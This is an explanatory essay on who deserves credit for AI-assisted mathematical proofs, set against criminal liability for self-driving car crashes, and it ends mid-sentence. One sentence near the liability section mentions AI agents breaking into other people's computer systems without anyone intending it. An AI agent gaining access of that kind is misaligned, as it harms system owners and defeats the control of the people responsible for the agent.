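# Who gets the credit when a prompted AI makes a discovery: the comparison with criminal responsibility for self-driving-car crashes

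## What is being divided, and among whom?

In 2026 AI systems settled a series of well-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Credit for each result could go to the person who posed the problem, the person who gave it to the AI system, the company that built the system, the system itself, or nobody. A similar question arises in criminal law when a self-driving car kills someone and nobody was steering. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the startup Physical Superintelligence announced on November 6, 2026, is a good first case because so many people contributed to it and they described its origin so differently.

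### One proof and its credit lines

Some formulas turn a string of zeros and ones into a number between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if such a formula is simple enough and its value varies, flipping some single bit must change the value noticeably. If this is true, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

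"Simple" here means that the formula is a low-degree polynomial. A bit's influence is the squared change in value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), Physical Superintelligence's announcement, gives an example on four bits: 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. According to the conjecture, however many bits there are, the largest influence is at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of the value and d is the degree. The new proof establishes this with the power 7. The best earlier bounds for general polynomials shrank exponentially as the degree grew.

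The link to quantum computers dates back to 1998, when Robert Beals and four co-authors showed that after T reads of the data, a quantum computer's chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can estimate that chance by reading the most influential bit, fixing its value, and repeating until the polynomial is nearly constant.

Even posing the problem took several people. Lance Fortnow and John Rogers raised the underlying question about quantum computers and random data in the late 1990s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked on it around 1999 without making progress. Around 2008, as Aaronson recalled in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, he noticed that an answer would follow from a statement about polynomials. Andris Ambainis had meanwhile made progress on a different problem that Aaronson had told him about, and the two wrote up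 both lines of work in *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (2009). Reviewers pointed out that the polynomial part only reduced one open problem to another. Specialists worked on it anyway and began calling it the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.

Physical Superintelligence supplied the harness and the person who ran it, David Turturean. A harness is software that plans an AI model's runs, checks its results and restarts it. Turturean developed this one at the company, scoped the problem, and ran the harness on the company's machines. It used many simultaneous instances of a non-public model from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Turturean (2026) reports in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* that the instances searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised other instances. Early in the run, before any of the paper's main statements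 existed, instances brought in a lemma by the mathematician David Reimer and a related inequality by Jeff Kahn, Michael Saks and Clifford Smyth, and set the goal of extending them.

The first complete proof came on the third day, with the power at 22 instead of 7. The company then told the system to work on related open problems, which is the only human instruction in Turturean's timeline of the run. While working on these, the instances brought the power down to 11 and then to 7. Afterwards, Turturean prompted an instance of the model to write a first draft of the paper, which he reviewed and edited.

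Jim Halverson's role is less clear. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says Halverson and Turturean led the effort. But Turturean is the paper's sole author, and thanks Halverson for discussions, for auditing the proof and for comments on a draft.

The proof then went through Lean, a proof assistant in which people or AI systems write definitions and proofs in a formal language. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, describes Lean's kernel as the component that verifies the logical steps. Both the main theorem and the conjecture in its original form passed. Passing almost rules out a gap in the argument, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. A Lean certificate also doesn't show who contributed which ideas.

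An earlier claimed proof of this conjecture had also been through that kind of check. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced it in *Quantum speedups need structure* (2019), and Aaronson congratulated them, worked through the whole paper and called the proof great. Then Paata Ivanisvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma, and Keller and Klein withdrew the paper.

Four theorists made the new proof readable: Li-Yang Tan, Carmen Strassle and Jordan Docter of Stanford, and Guy Blanc of MIT. They had themselves settled a special case of the prediction about quantum computers in August 2026. Aaronson put them in touch with the company, and they wrote an exposition, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), making some use of Anthropic's public models. They took no payment from either company, do not plan to publish the exposition in a journal or at a conference, and attribute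 all its key ideas to the original proof.

The exposition also shows how much of the argument was old. At every input, each bit can be given a weight so that flipping any group of bits changes the polynomial's value by at most the group's total weight. Avantika Agarwal and Shalev Ben-David had already proved that these weights can be chosen to total at most a constant times d², and this is the only step that uses the low degree. The new step is an inequality showing that if a yes-or-no function has small weights at enough inputs, some bit has a large influence. Blanc and colleagues knew of no earlier proof of even its simplest case. To apply it, one cuts the polynomial's values at a threshold to get a yes-or-no function, then averages over thresholds to get back to the polynomial. Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang had proposed a similar plan in 2023 around a different central inequality, but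 theirs is false as stated, and Turturean's paper contains a counterexample.

So the sequence of events is fairly clear. The credit lines still differ:

| Account | Who found the proof | Part of the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Superintelligence | "PSI Research" in the page's author field; in the text, first the research system and later "we" | The system ran instances of it |
| Turturean | Turturean is sole author, but does not call himself the discoverer | It produced the mathematical statements |
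| Blanc and colleagues | Turturean | He used it, together with the company's system |
| Aaronson | "An AI"; congratulations go to Turturean, Halverson, the company and Claude | It shares in the congratulations |

Turturean claims less credit for himself than Blanc and colleagues give him. Aaronson congratulates Claude but leaves out Anthropic, which trained it. He also writes that he does not know what role the harness played compared with the model. Without knowing that, an outsider can hardly say whether Physical Superintelligence or Anthropic supplied the decisive part.

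There was no settled convention elsewhere either. Later the same month, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson referred to the "Alpöge/Anthropic" proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. That label joins a person's surname to a company's name. In the same sentence, he attributed two proofs of another major result, VP ≠ VNP, to OpenAI and Anthropic without naming a person.

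### The roles, and the kinds of credit

Aaronson and Ambainis are the *problem posers*, the people who first stated the conjecture that the AI system proved. Turturean is the *prompter*, who gave the AI system the task and ran it. The term applies whether a prompter guides the system closely or hardly at all. Turturean also built the harness, a separate job that someone else may do in other cases. Anthropic is the *developer*, the company that built and trained the model. Physical Superintelligence provided the harness and the machines, but it is not a developer in this sense. The other claimants are the earlier authors whose ideas went into the proof, the people who checked and explained it, and the model itself, if a model can be a claimant.

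They might share several goods. *Discovery credit* is recognition for having found a result. *Authorship* is having one's name on a paper, and most publishers also require authors to answer for what the paper contains. It is easy to have one without the other. Blanc and colleagues wrote an exposition and claim no part of the discovery. The model produced the mathematics and a first draft of the paper but is not an author.

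*Inventorship* is the legal status of having conceived a patented invention. It hardly arises for a theorem, since patent law does not protect pure mathematics, but it would arise for a drug molecule that an AI system designed. Prizes require a more exact division of credit than congratulations do, because a committee has to decide whom to pay. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 2000, and it could not decide who should receive the money from a label that joins two names with a slash.

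A theorem is not always named after the person who proved it. Fermat's Last Theorem is named after the man who stated it, not Andrew Wiles, who proved it. If the same habit holds, the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture will keep its name as a theorem, and the people who posed it will have a lasting honor that the prompter lacks.

How to divide any of this depends on what credit is for, and one of its purposes is reward. Aaronson reports that experts in Fourier analysis and graduate students centered whole research programs on this conjecture, and the prospect of recognition is presumably one reason people commit years to a problem they may never solve. A model will work on a problem without that incentive, but the people who choose problems, build harnesses and pay for the computing might need it.

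Credit also identifies who will answer for a mistake. Turturean states that AI models produced the mathematical statements, and in the same disclosure he takes responsibility for the paper's correctness. His name on the paper is therefore more a guarantee than a claim to have had the ideas. Keller and Klein gave the same guarantee in 2019 and honored it when they withdrew their paper. A model could not have done that for them in any way that a journal or a colleague would recognize.

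Finally, credit is part of the record of how a result came about, which later researchers need to repeat the method or judge how far to trust the result. A list of names is a poor record of this, and Turturean's timeline is a better one. It gives the order in which the main statements were first proposed and the order in which proofs of them first existed, and it traces the opening moves to instances of the model. But the model is not public, so outsiders cannot rerun it to see what it does without the harness, or what the harness does with a weaker model.

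These purposes may favor different claimants. Accountability favors crediting Turturean, who can correct or retract the paper. An honest record has to include the model, whether or not it deserves praise. Reward is the hardest to settle because it depends on whose effort is scarce and would otherwise go elsewhere. The answer may be changing quickly in a field where a three-day run can finish what specialists had attempted for over a decade.

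### Three senses of responsibility

Arguments over credit and blame are about who was responsible for an outcome, and "responsible" has several meanings. A person or thing is *causally* responsible for an outcome if it helped bring the outcome about. In this sense Reimer, whose lemma dates from 2000, is partly responsible for the proof, and so is the electricity supply to the company's computers. Causal responsibility is so widely shared that it does not earn credit by itself.

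People are *morally* responsible when they deserve praise or blame for what happened. This usually requires some understanding of what they were doing and some control over it. They are *legally* responsible when a legal rule attaches consequences to them, which does not always coincide with moral fault. An employer may owe damages for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong, and plenty of blameworthy conduct is legal. Criminal responsibility is a narrow form of legal responsibility. It means liability to punishment, and it normally requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind.

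In the Aaronson-Ambainis case, what caused the discovery is mostly known, except for how much the harness and the model each contributed. The law adds little, since no statute determines who discovered a theorem. The remaining question is moral. Turturean chose a problem, built a system that could work on it and let the system run. The credit lines already disagree on whether that gave him enough understanding and control to deserve praise for the proof itself, or only for choosing the problem and building the system.

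A fatal crash with a self-driving car is a natural comparison because the two situations have a similar structure. A person sets a goal by entering a destination, a machine chooses the means, and a company built the machine. Turturean's goal was a theorem, the instances of the model found a proof using Reimer's lemma, and Anthropic had trained the model. In neither case does the person who set the goal choose the decisive step, whether that is an inequality about yes-or-no functions or a failure to brake. Mathematicians can postpone deciding whom to credit, but after a death a prosecutor has to decide whom to charge, if anyone, and several legislatures have begun to write rules for that decision. The comparison rests on this shared structure, not on law, and it is weakened by a difference in what people wanted. A prosecutor seeks to punish someone for a harm that usually nobody in the car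 wanted, whereas Turturean wanted exactly the outcome he got.

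## Who is criminally responsible when a self-driving car kills someone?

In the two American prosecutions with the fullest public record, the person in the driver's seat was held criminally responsible. One was an Uber employee whose test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The other was a limousine-service driver whose Tesla killed two people in Gardena, California, in 2019 while on Autopilot. Prosecutors charged neither Uber nor Tesla. Britain, France and Germany have written rules that shift part of the responsibility from the driver, though the main British rules are not yet in force.

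### An act and a guilty mind

Lawyers call the prohibited act *actus reus* and the guilty state of mind *mens rea*. Doing nothing can count as the act, but only for someone who had a duty to do something. In most American states, a stranger who watches a swimmer drown has committed no crime, but a lifeguard on duty may have.

Drivers rarely mean to kill anyone, so prosecutions for fatal crashes usually depend on proving recklessness or criminal negligence. The Model Penal Code, a model law that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have borrowed from, defines both. Reckless people know about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregard it. Criminally negligent people fail to notice such a risk when they should have. In both cases, their conduct must depart grossly from how a reasonable person would act, so the ordinary carelessness that can lose a civil lawsuit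 is not enough. A driver who knows the brakes are failing and sets off anyway is reckless, while one who has overlooked a brake warning light for a month may be criminally negligent.

These rules are hard to apply to errors by driving software. The software fails to brake, but it has no state of mind for a court to judge, and punishing a machine raises problems of its own. The people involved do have states of mind, but a passenger only entered a destination, and an engineer only approved a braking threshold months earlier. To convict that engineer, a prosecutor would have to prove that the threshold caused the death and that approving it was a gross departure from reasonable engineering. But everyone in the field expects the software to make some errors, and a threshold that prevents many crashes may be a sensible choice even if it contributes to one. If dozens of people each made a small,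 defensible choice, there may be nobody to convict, which is one version of what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Companies can commit crimes in the United States, but prosecuting the company does not remove the difficulty, because a court usually has to find the guilty act and state of mind in some person who acted for the company. In Arizona, for most serious offenses, prosecutors must show that directors or a senior manager took part in the conduct, authorized it or recklessly tolerated it.

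### Who has to watch the road

What the law expects of a person in the car depends on what the car can do. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels:

- **Level 0:** The person does all the driving. The car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- **Level 1:** The car either steers or controls its speed.
- **Level 2:** The car does both, but the person must watch the road constantly.
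- **Level 3:** The car does all the driving in certain conditions. The person may stop watching but must take over on request.
- **Level 4:** The car does all the driving in certain conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop without help.
- **Level 5:** The car can drive anywhere a person could.

The important boundary for criminal law is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is driving, however much the car helps. Tesla's Autopilot was a Level 2 system at the time of the Gardena crash.

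Uber's test car is harder to classify. Uber had designed its software to do all the driving on routes it had mapped, as a Level 4 system would. But the software was unfinished, and the company employed safety drivers to watch the car and take over when it made a mistake.

### Tempe, 2018

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents. Just before 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo SUV driven by Uber's software was approaching at about 44 mph. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car, streaming a television show on her phone.

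The car's data and its inward-facing camera allow an unusually exact reconstruction:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes it is stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
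| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; withholds braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Starts a gradual slowdown and sounds an alert | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Herzberg died at the scene.

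Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The software was also designed to discard an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it could not track Herzberg as a single object moving steadily across the road.

Uber also chose the one-second delay deliberately, because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, the software withheld braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. It did not alert the safety driver when that second began. Afterwards, it would brake as hard as it was permitted to only if that could still prevent the collision. In Tempe, maximum braking could not prevent it, so the car only began to slow down.

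Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

Uber relied on the safety driver to make up for these limits, but it had also made that job harder. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at its safety drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Its cars had traveled the route about 50,000 times, and other safety drivers told investigators they occasionally came across people crossing mid-block.

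The evidence against Vasquez was also strong. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time.

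The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing causes: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against inattention; Herzberg's decision to cross there; and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. These are findings of causal responsibility. The NTSB's regulations do not allow it to assign fault.

The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, had previously worked with Uber and passed the case to neighboring Yavapai County. On March 4, 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation." She did not explain why, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. One possible reason is that the failings the NTSB later described were spread over software design,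 staffing and supervision, and several had a technical rationale, which would make it hard to prove gross negligence or recklessness by any one senior manager.

In the same letter, Polk (2019) returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen" that night. She raised this question, which is central to criminal negligence, only about the person in the car. The NTSB later concluded that a company testing in a city should anticipate people crossing mid-block, and that Uber had not adequately managed the risk that its software would fail to recognize them or predict their path.

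Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on July 28, 2023, and Judge David Garbarino placed her on three years of supervised probation. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) also required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. It left open whether the offense would count as a felony or a misdemeanor. ABC15's *Back-up driver in deadly Uber crash pleads guilty to reduced charge* (2023) reported that the offense would become a misdemeanor only if she completed her probation.

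The charge against Vasquez changed from negligent homicide to endangerment. In Arizona, negligent homicide means causing a death through criminal negligence, while endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, whether or not anyone dies. Vasquez therefore admitted to a worse state of mind, because reckless people know the risk they are taking, but her conviction does not depend on her having caused Herzberg's death.

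### Gardena, 2019

The Gardena crash involved a car that anyone could buy. On December 29, 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla Model S on a freeway that turns into a city street. The car left the freeway at 74 mph, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez.

Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Aziz Riad in October 2021 with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported for the Associated Press that the charging documents did not mention Autopilot, although the federal road-safety regulator had confirmed that it was on. The omission makes legal sense because Riad was the driver of a Level 2 car, so prosecutors did not have to prove anything about its software.

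Autopilot came up at the preliminary hearing in May 2022, where a judge had to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. Courthouse News' *Judge orders trial in Tesla autopilot manslaughter case* reports that Tesla engineer Eloy Rubio-Blanco testified that Aziz Riad had turned Autopilot on about 20 minutes before the crash. Riad had set the speed himself, first to 77 mph, then 78 and finally 75. The car gave no hands-off warnings because his hands were on the wheel. There was no sign that he steered or braked before the collision. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Driver Must Stand Trial for Deadly Tesla Crash in California* reports that crash data showed nobody had touched the brakes in the six minutes before the crash.

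The two sides argued about whether Aziz Riad had been grossly negligent. In California, gross negligence means acting in a way that creates a high risk of death or serious injury, when a reasonable person would have recognized the risk. The prosecutor, Brandy Chase, stressed that Riad "did nothing." His lawyer, Arthur Barens, replied that driving at 74 mph on a city street would normally lead to a ticket, and that this was a felony case only because people had died. He also challenged the evidence that the light was red, which came from a witness because the security video was unclear. Judge Teresa Magno sent the case to trial.

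Aziz Riad pleaded no contest, which in this setting has the same effect as a guilty plea, so the case never reached a jury. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but a judge gave him two years of probation, with 90 days of house arrest and community service, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*. In December 2023 he was also ordered to pay more than $23,000 in restitution to the victims' families.

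Tesla recalled more than two million cars on the day of that restitution decision, according to Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023). The recall followed a two-year federal investigation and concerned the system that checks whether drivers using Autopilot are paying attention. Donald Slavik, a lawyer for the Alcazar Lopez family, argued that the Gardena crash would probably not have happened if Tesla had limited Autopilot to controlled-access highways.

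### Does blame land on the nearest human?

Critics see cases like these as examples of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, in which a human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, protecting the system and the organization behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) applies the idea to people who had only limited control over what went wrong, including the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left them to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practiced.

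The Tempe crash partly fits this description. Vasquez, who was in the car, was the only person convicted, although the NTSB found failings throughout Uber's testing program. She had almost no control in the last second, when the car's software suppressed braking without alerting her. But for several seconds before that, she could have looked at the road and stopped the car. Her job was to watch the road, and Uber's policy prohibited using a phone.

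People do this job badly. Research that the NTSB reviewed shows that operators pay less attention as automation becomes more reliable, because they rarely have anything to correct. A second person in the car, or regular checks of the camera footage, would have made Vasquez's inattention less likely. She therefore deserved only part of the blame. But Rachel Mitchell, by then the Maricopa County Attorney, said in a statement that safety must always be a driver's first priority, whatever technology the driver has (quoted in Armstrong & Getty, *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case*, 2023).

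Elish's idea explains less about the Gardena crash, because Aziz Riad chose the speed and could have braked at any time during the six minutes before it. The case against him would have looked much the same if he had been using ordinary cruise control.

Even so, Tesla had some influence over Aziz Riad's attention. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that Autopilot encouraged drivers' confidence but had weak controls on how they used it. Riad kept a hand on the wheel, which satisfied the car's check that he was paying attention. A driver who gets no warnings may wrongly conclude that he is doing enough, although that hardly excuses failing to notice that the freeway has ended.

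Experts quoted in The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) saw the charges as a warning to other drivers not to rely on such systems. That is a reasonable purpose for a prosecution as long as drivers can still act on the warning. A Level 4 taxi with an empty front seat has no driver to warn or blame, so legislators have had to choose someone else to hold responsible.

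### Laws that move responsibility

The most detailed scheme is Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which defines self-driving strictly. A car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Neither the Uber test car nor the Gardena Tesla could qualify, because both depended on a person to watch the road.

If a car qualifies and the government authorizes it, the person in the driver's seat becomes a *user-in-charge* while the car drives itself. A user-in-charge is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it, and does not commit an offense through the way the car drives. For example, if the car runs a red light and kills someone, the user-in-charge is not guilty of dangerous driving.

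The immunity has limits. The car may issue a "transition demand," which gives the user-in-charge a set period to take over. The car must keep driving safely during that period and cope safely if the person does not respond. Once the period ends, the user-in-charge can again be liable for the driving, except for harm caused by the car's own failure to cope. People also lose the immunity if they tamper with the equipment to make the car drive itself where it isn't authorized to. They remain responsible for matters other than the driving itself, such as being fit and qualified to drive.

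Every authorized car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which will often be its manufacturer or software developer. This company has general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal when it drives itself. If the car does something that would be an offense if a human driver did it, it commits a "traffic infraction," and the government can suspend or withdraw its authorization. When deciding whether an infraction occurred, officials must assume that nothing can be proved about what an imaginary driver was thinking. For a taxi with no user-in-charge, a separately licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey.

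None of this makes the company guilty of homicide when its car kills someone. The main criminal offenses for companies are giving the government false or misleading safety information and withholding safety information they have a duty to provide. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

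Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, but the company can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions. The person the company nominated as responsible for the information also commits the basic offense unless they took such precautions, and so does a senior manager who consented to the offense. This avoids much of the search for a guilty mind among dozens of engineers, because the prohibited act is now something the company itself does when dealing with the regulator.

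Such an offense would have been little use in Tempe, because Arizona had not asked the company for any information that it could have misrepresented. The NTSB criticized the state for having no safety-focused approval process for test cars.

The Act also creates offenses for other people. Someone who uses a car with neither a driver nor licensed oversight could face life imprisonment if it kills someone. A user-in-charge could face the same penalty if a death results from letting a car drive itself when its condition is obviously dangerous.

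As of June 12, 2026, most of these rules had no start date, including the immunity, the company's duties and the information offenses. The government has aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. Two smaller changes took effect on January 1, 2026, so the existing offenses of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts now also cover software.

France goes further, because the manufacturer can be held criminally liable for the death itself. Under a 2021 ordinance in force since September 2022, drivers are not criminally liable for what an automated system does while it is properly in control. The manufacturer can instead be guilty of involuntary homicide or injury, but only if a prosecutor proves a fault in how it implemented the system. Drivers become liable again if they ignore a request to take over or an instruction from the police.

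Germany relies more on its ordinary criminal law. Since 2017 it has allowed drivers of suitably automated cars to turn their attention away from traffic, provided they stay alert enough to take over when the car prompts them or when the need is obvious. A 2021 law allows driverless cars in approved areas. Each car needs a *technical supervisor*, a person who can remotely shut it down or approve maneuvers. Under German law only people can commit crimes, so a prosecutor would look for negligence by the supervisor or by someone at the manufacturer. Companies can face administrative fines. The technical supervisor could become a new moral crumple zone, particularly if one person must supervise many cars.

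American states have mostly relied on traffic penalties and permits. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which the state's motor vehicle department can consider when deciding whether to restrict the company's permit. Texas traffic law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator. These measures require no guilty mind, but they carry much less condemnation than a criminal conviction.

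Federal prosecutors have used an approach close to the British one. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to NHTSA. In November 2024, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The charge concerned what people at Cruise had written about the crash, so prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had a guilty mind with respect to the driving.

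A similar debate arose in 2026 over whether to prosecute companies whose AI agents break into other people's computer systems. The main US hacking statute covers *intentional* access without authorization, so a prosecutor would struggle if an agent broke in without anyone at the company intending it.

### Dividing fault by percentage

Civil courts can blame both the driver and the company. Under *comparative fault*, a jury divides responsibility among the parties by percentage. Civil cases require much less proof than criminal ones, and ordinary carelessness or a defective product can be enough for liability.

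The leading example is *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33 percent to Tesla. The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla owed about $43 million of that, since Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new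 trial, leaving Tesla to pursue the case in a federal appeals court.

McGee, like Vasquez and Aziz Riad, failed to watch the road while a machine was driving or helping to drive. But the Miami jury could hold McGee mainly responsible and still examine what Tesla had done. The punitive damages also brought the case closer to criminal law than the percentages suggest, because Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Herzberg's husband and daughter, the first family members to settle, reached an agreement with Uber within two weeks of the crash, so no jury assessed the company's conduct in their case.

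A drawback of dividing responsibility into percentages is that one party's share can grow only if another's shrinks. Criminal guilt does not work like that. If two people rob a bank, each is fully guilty, and convicting one does not make the other less guilty. Vasquez's guilt was not a reason to clear Uber, and Polk had in any case cleared the company before anyone charged Vasquez.

Praise for the Aaronson-Ambainis proof could work like guilt, so that Turturean and the team that trained Anthropic's model might each deserve it in full. Prize money would have to be divided like damages, into shares that add up to 100 percent.

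## Is the prompter more like a driver or a passenger?

Some people who prompt an AI system type one question and come back for the answer, while others spend days rejecting bad arguments and having the model try new approaches. If praise for a discovery depends on what a person did, these people shouldn't all get the same amount. Criminal law already treats people in a car differently according to whether they were driving, riding or monitoring the software for an employer, and each role roughly corresponds to a kind of prompter.

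### Three roles in a car

A passenger names a destination, while a driver chooses the route and works the controls. A safety driver, like Vasquez in Tempe, is supposed to watch the software and step in when it makes a mistake.

A prompter who makes a single request resembles a passenger who names the destination and leaves the route to the driver. The credit line for one result from July 2026 fits this description, whatever happened during the run. The result concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which holds that if a polynomial rule for moving the points of a space scales volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial rule can undo it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, had Claude Fable 5 working on the question during the World Cup final on July 19, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The next day he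 announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the counterexample.

Prompters who already know roughly how an argument should go are closer to drivers, because they choose the route. The University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* explains that researchers can sketch an argument in words and have an AI agent turn it into a formal lemma or theorem with a proof. It adds that agents increasingly find proofs without a sketch, especially standard ones. A mathematician could therefore go from driver to passenger in one afternoon without changing tools.

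OpenAI's staff worked more like safety drivers when they tested a model on First Proof, a set of research problems for AI systems. OpenAI says in *First Proof submissions* that it ran the model "with limited human supervision" and that staff sometimes suggested strategies for it to retry.

One person can also take several roles in turn. Turturean built the harness, which made him a maker of part of the car. He was mostly a passenger during the Aaronson-Ambainis run, and his review of the paper afterwards was closer to a safety driver's job.

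Nobody seems to have published this comparison for discovery credit. The nearest match is an example by David Danks and Mike Kirby in Fast Company Middle East's *Who's to blame when AI goes awry?*, also discussed in *The AI responsibility dilemma*. An empty self-driving taxi parks itself to reduce congestion and air pollution, then hits a pedestrian on its way to a customer. Danks and Kirby ask who deserves praise for the parking and blame for the injury, and they doubt that current theories of moral responsibility suit such cases. In a November 2025 headline, the car news site Electrek similarly complained that Tesla's driving software gets the credit when it works well, but the driver gets the blame when it fails (*When Tesla's FSD works well, it gets credit*). Neither example involves a discovery, so the match between driving roles and prompting styles needs separate justification.

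### How much does the prompt matter?

If drivers deserve more credit than passengers because they affect the route, it matters whether prompters affect the AI's route to a discovery. The best-documented prompt is the one used for the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which OpenAI announced in July 2026.

The conjecture is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. A cycle is a closed loop in a graph, and a bridge is an edge whose removal would cut one part of the graph off from the rest. According to the conjecture, every graph without a bridge has a list of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the borders of the six faces are cycles, and each of the 12 edges lies on two faces. The same method works for any bridgeless graph that can be drawn on paper without edges crossing. Several mathematicians posed the general question in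 the 1970s.

OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* lists the company as its only author. OpenAI also published its instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*, where it defines the terms and asks the model to resolve the conjecture completely. *AI solves 50 year old maths problem* quotes more of the wording. OpenAI told the model to assume that a full proof existed and not to search the internet for earlier attempts. The model was to send up to 64 subagents after different approaches, with some assigned only to hunt for errors. OpenAI warned that it would reject partial results. It also ruled out reducing the problem to an equally hard lemma and calling the proof nearly done, which is a common way of fooling oneself in mathematics. The model had to spend at least eight hours on the problem "before even thinking of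 returning or giving up."

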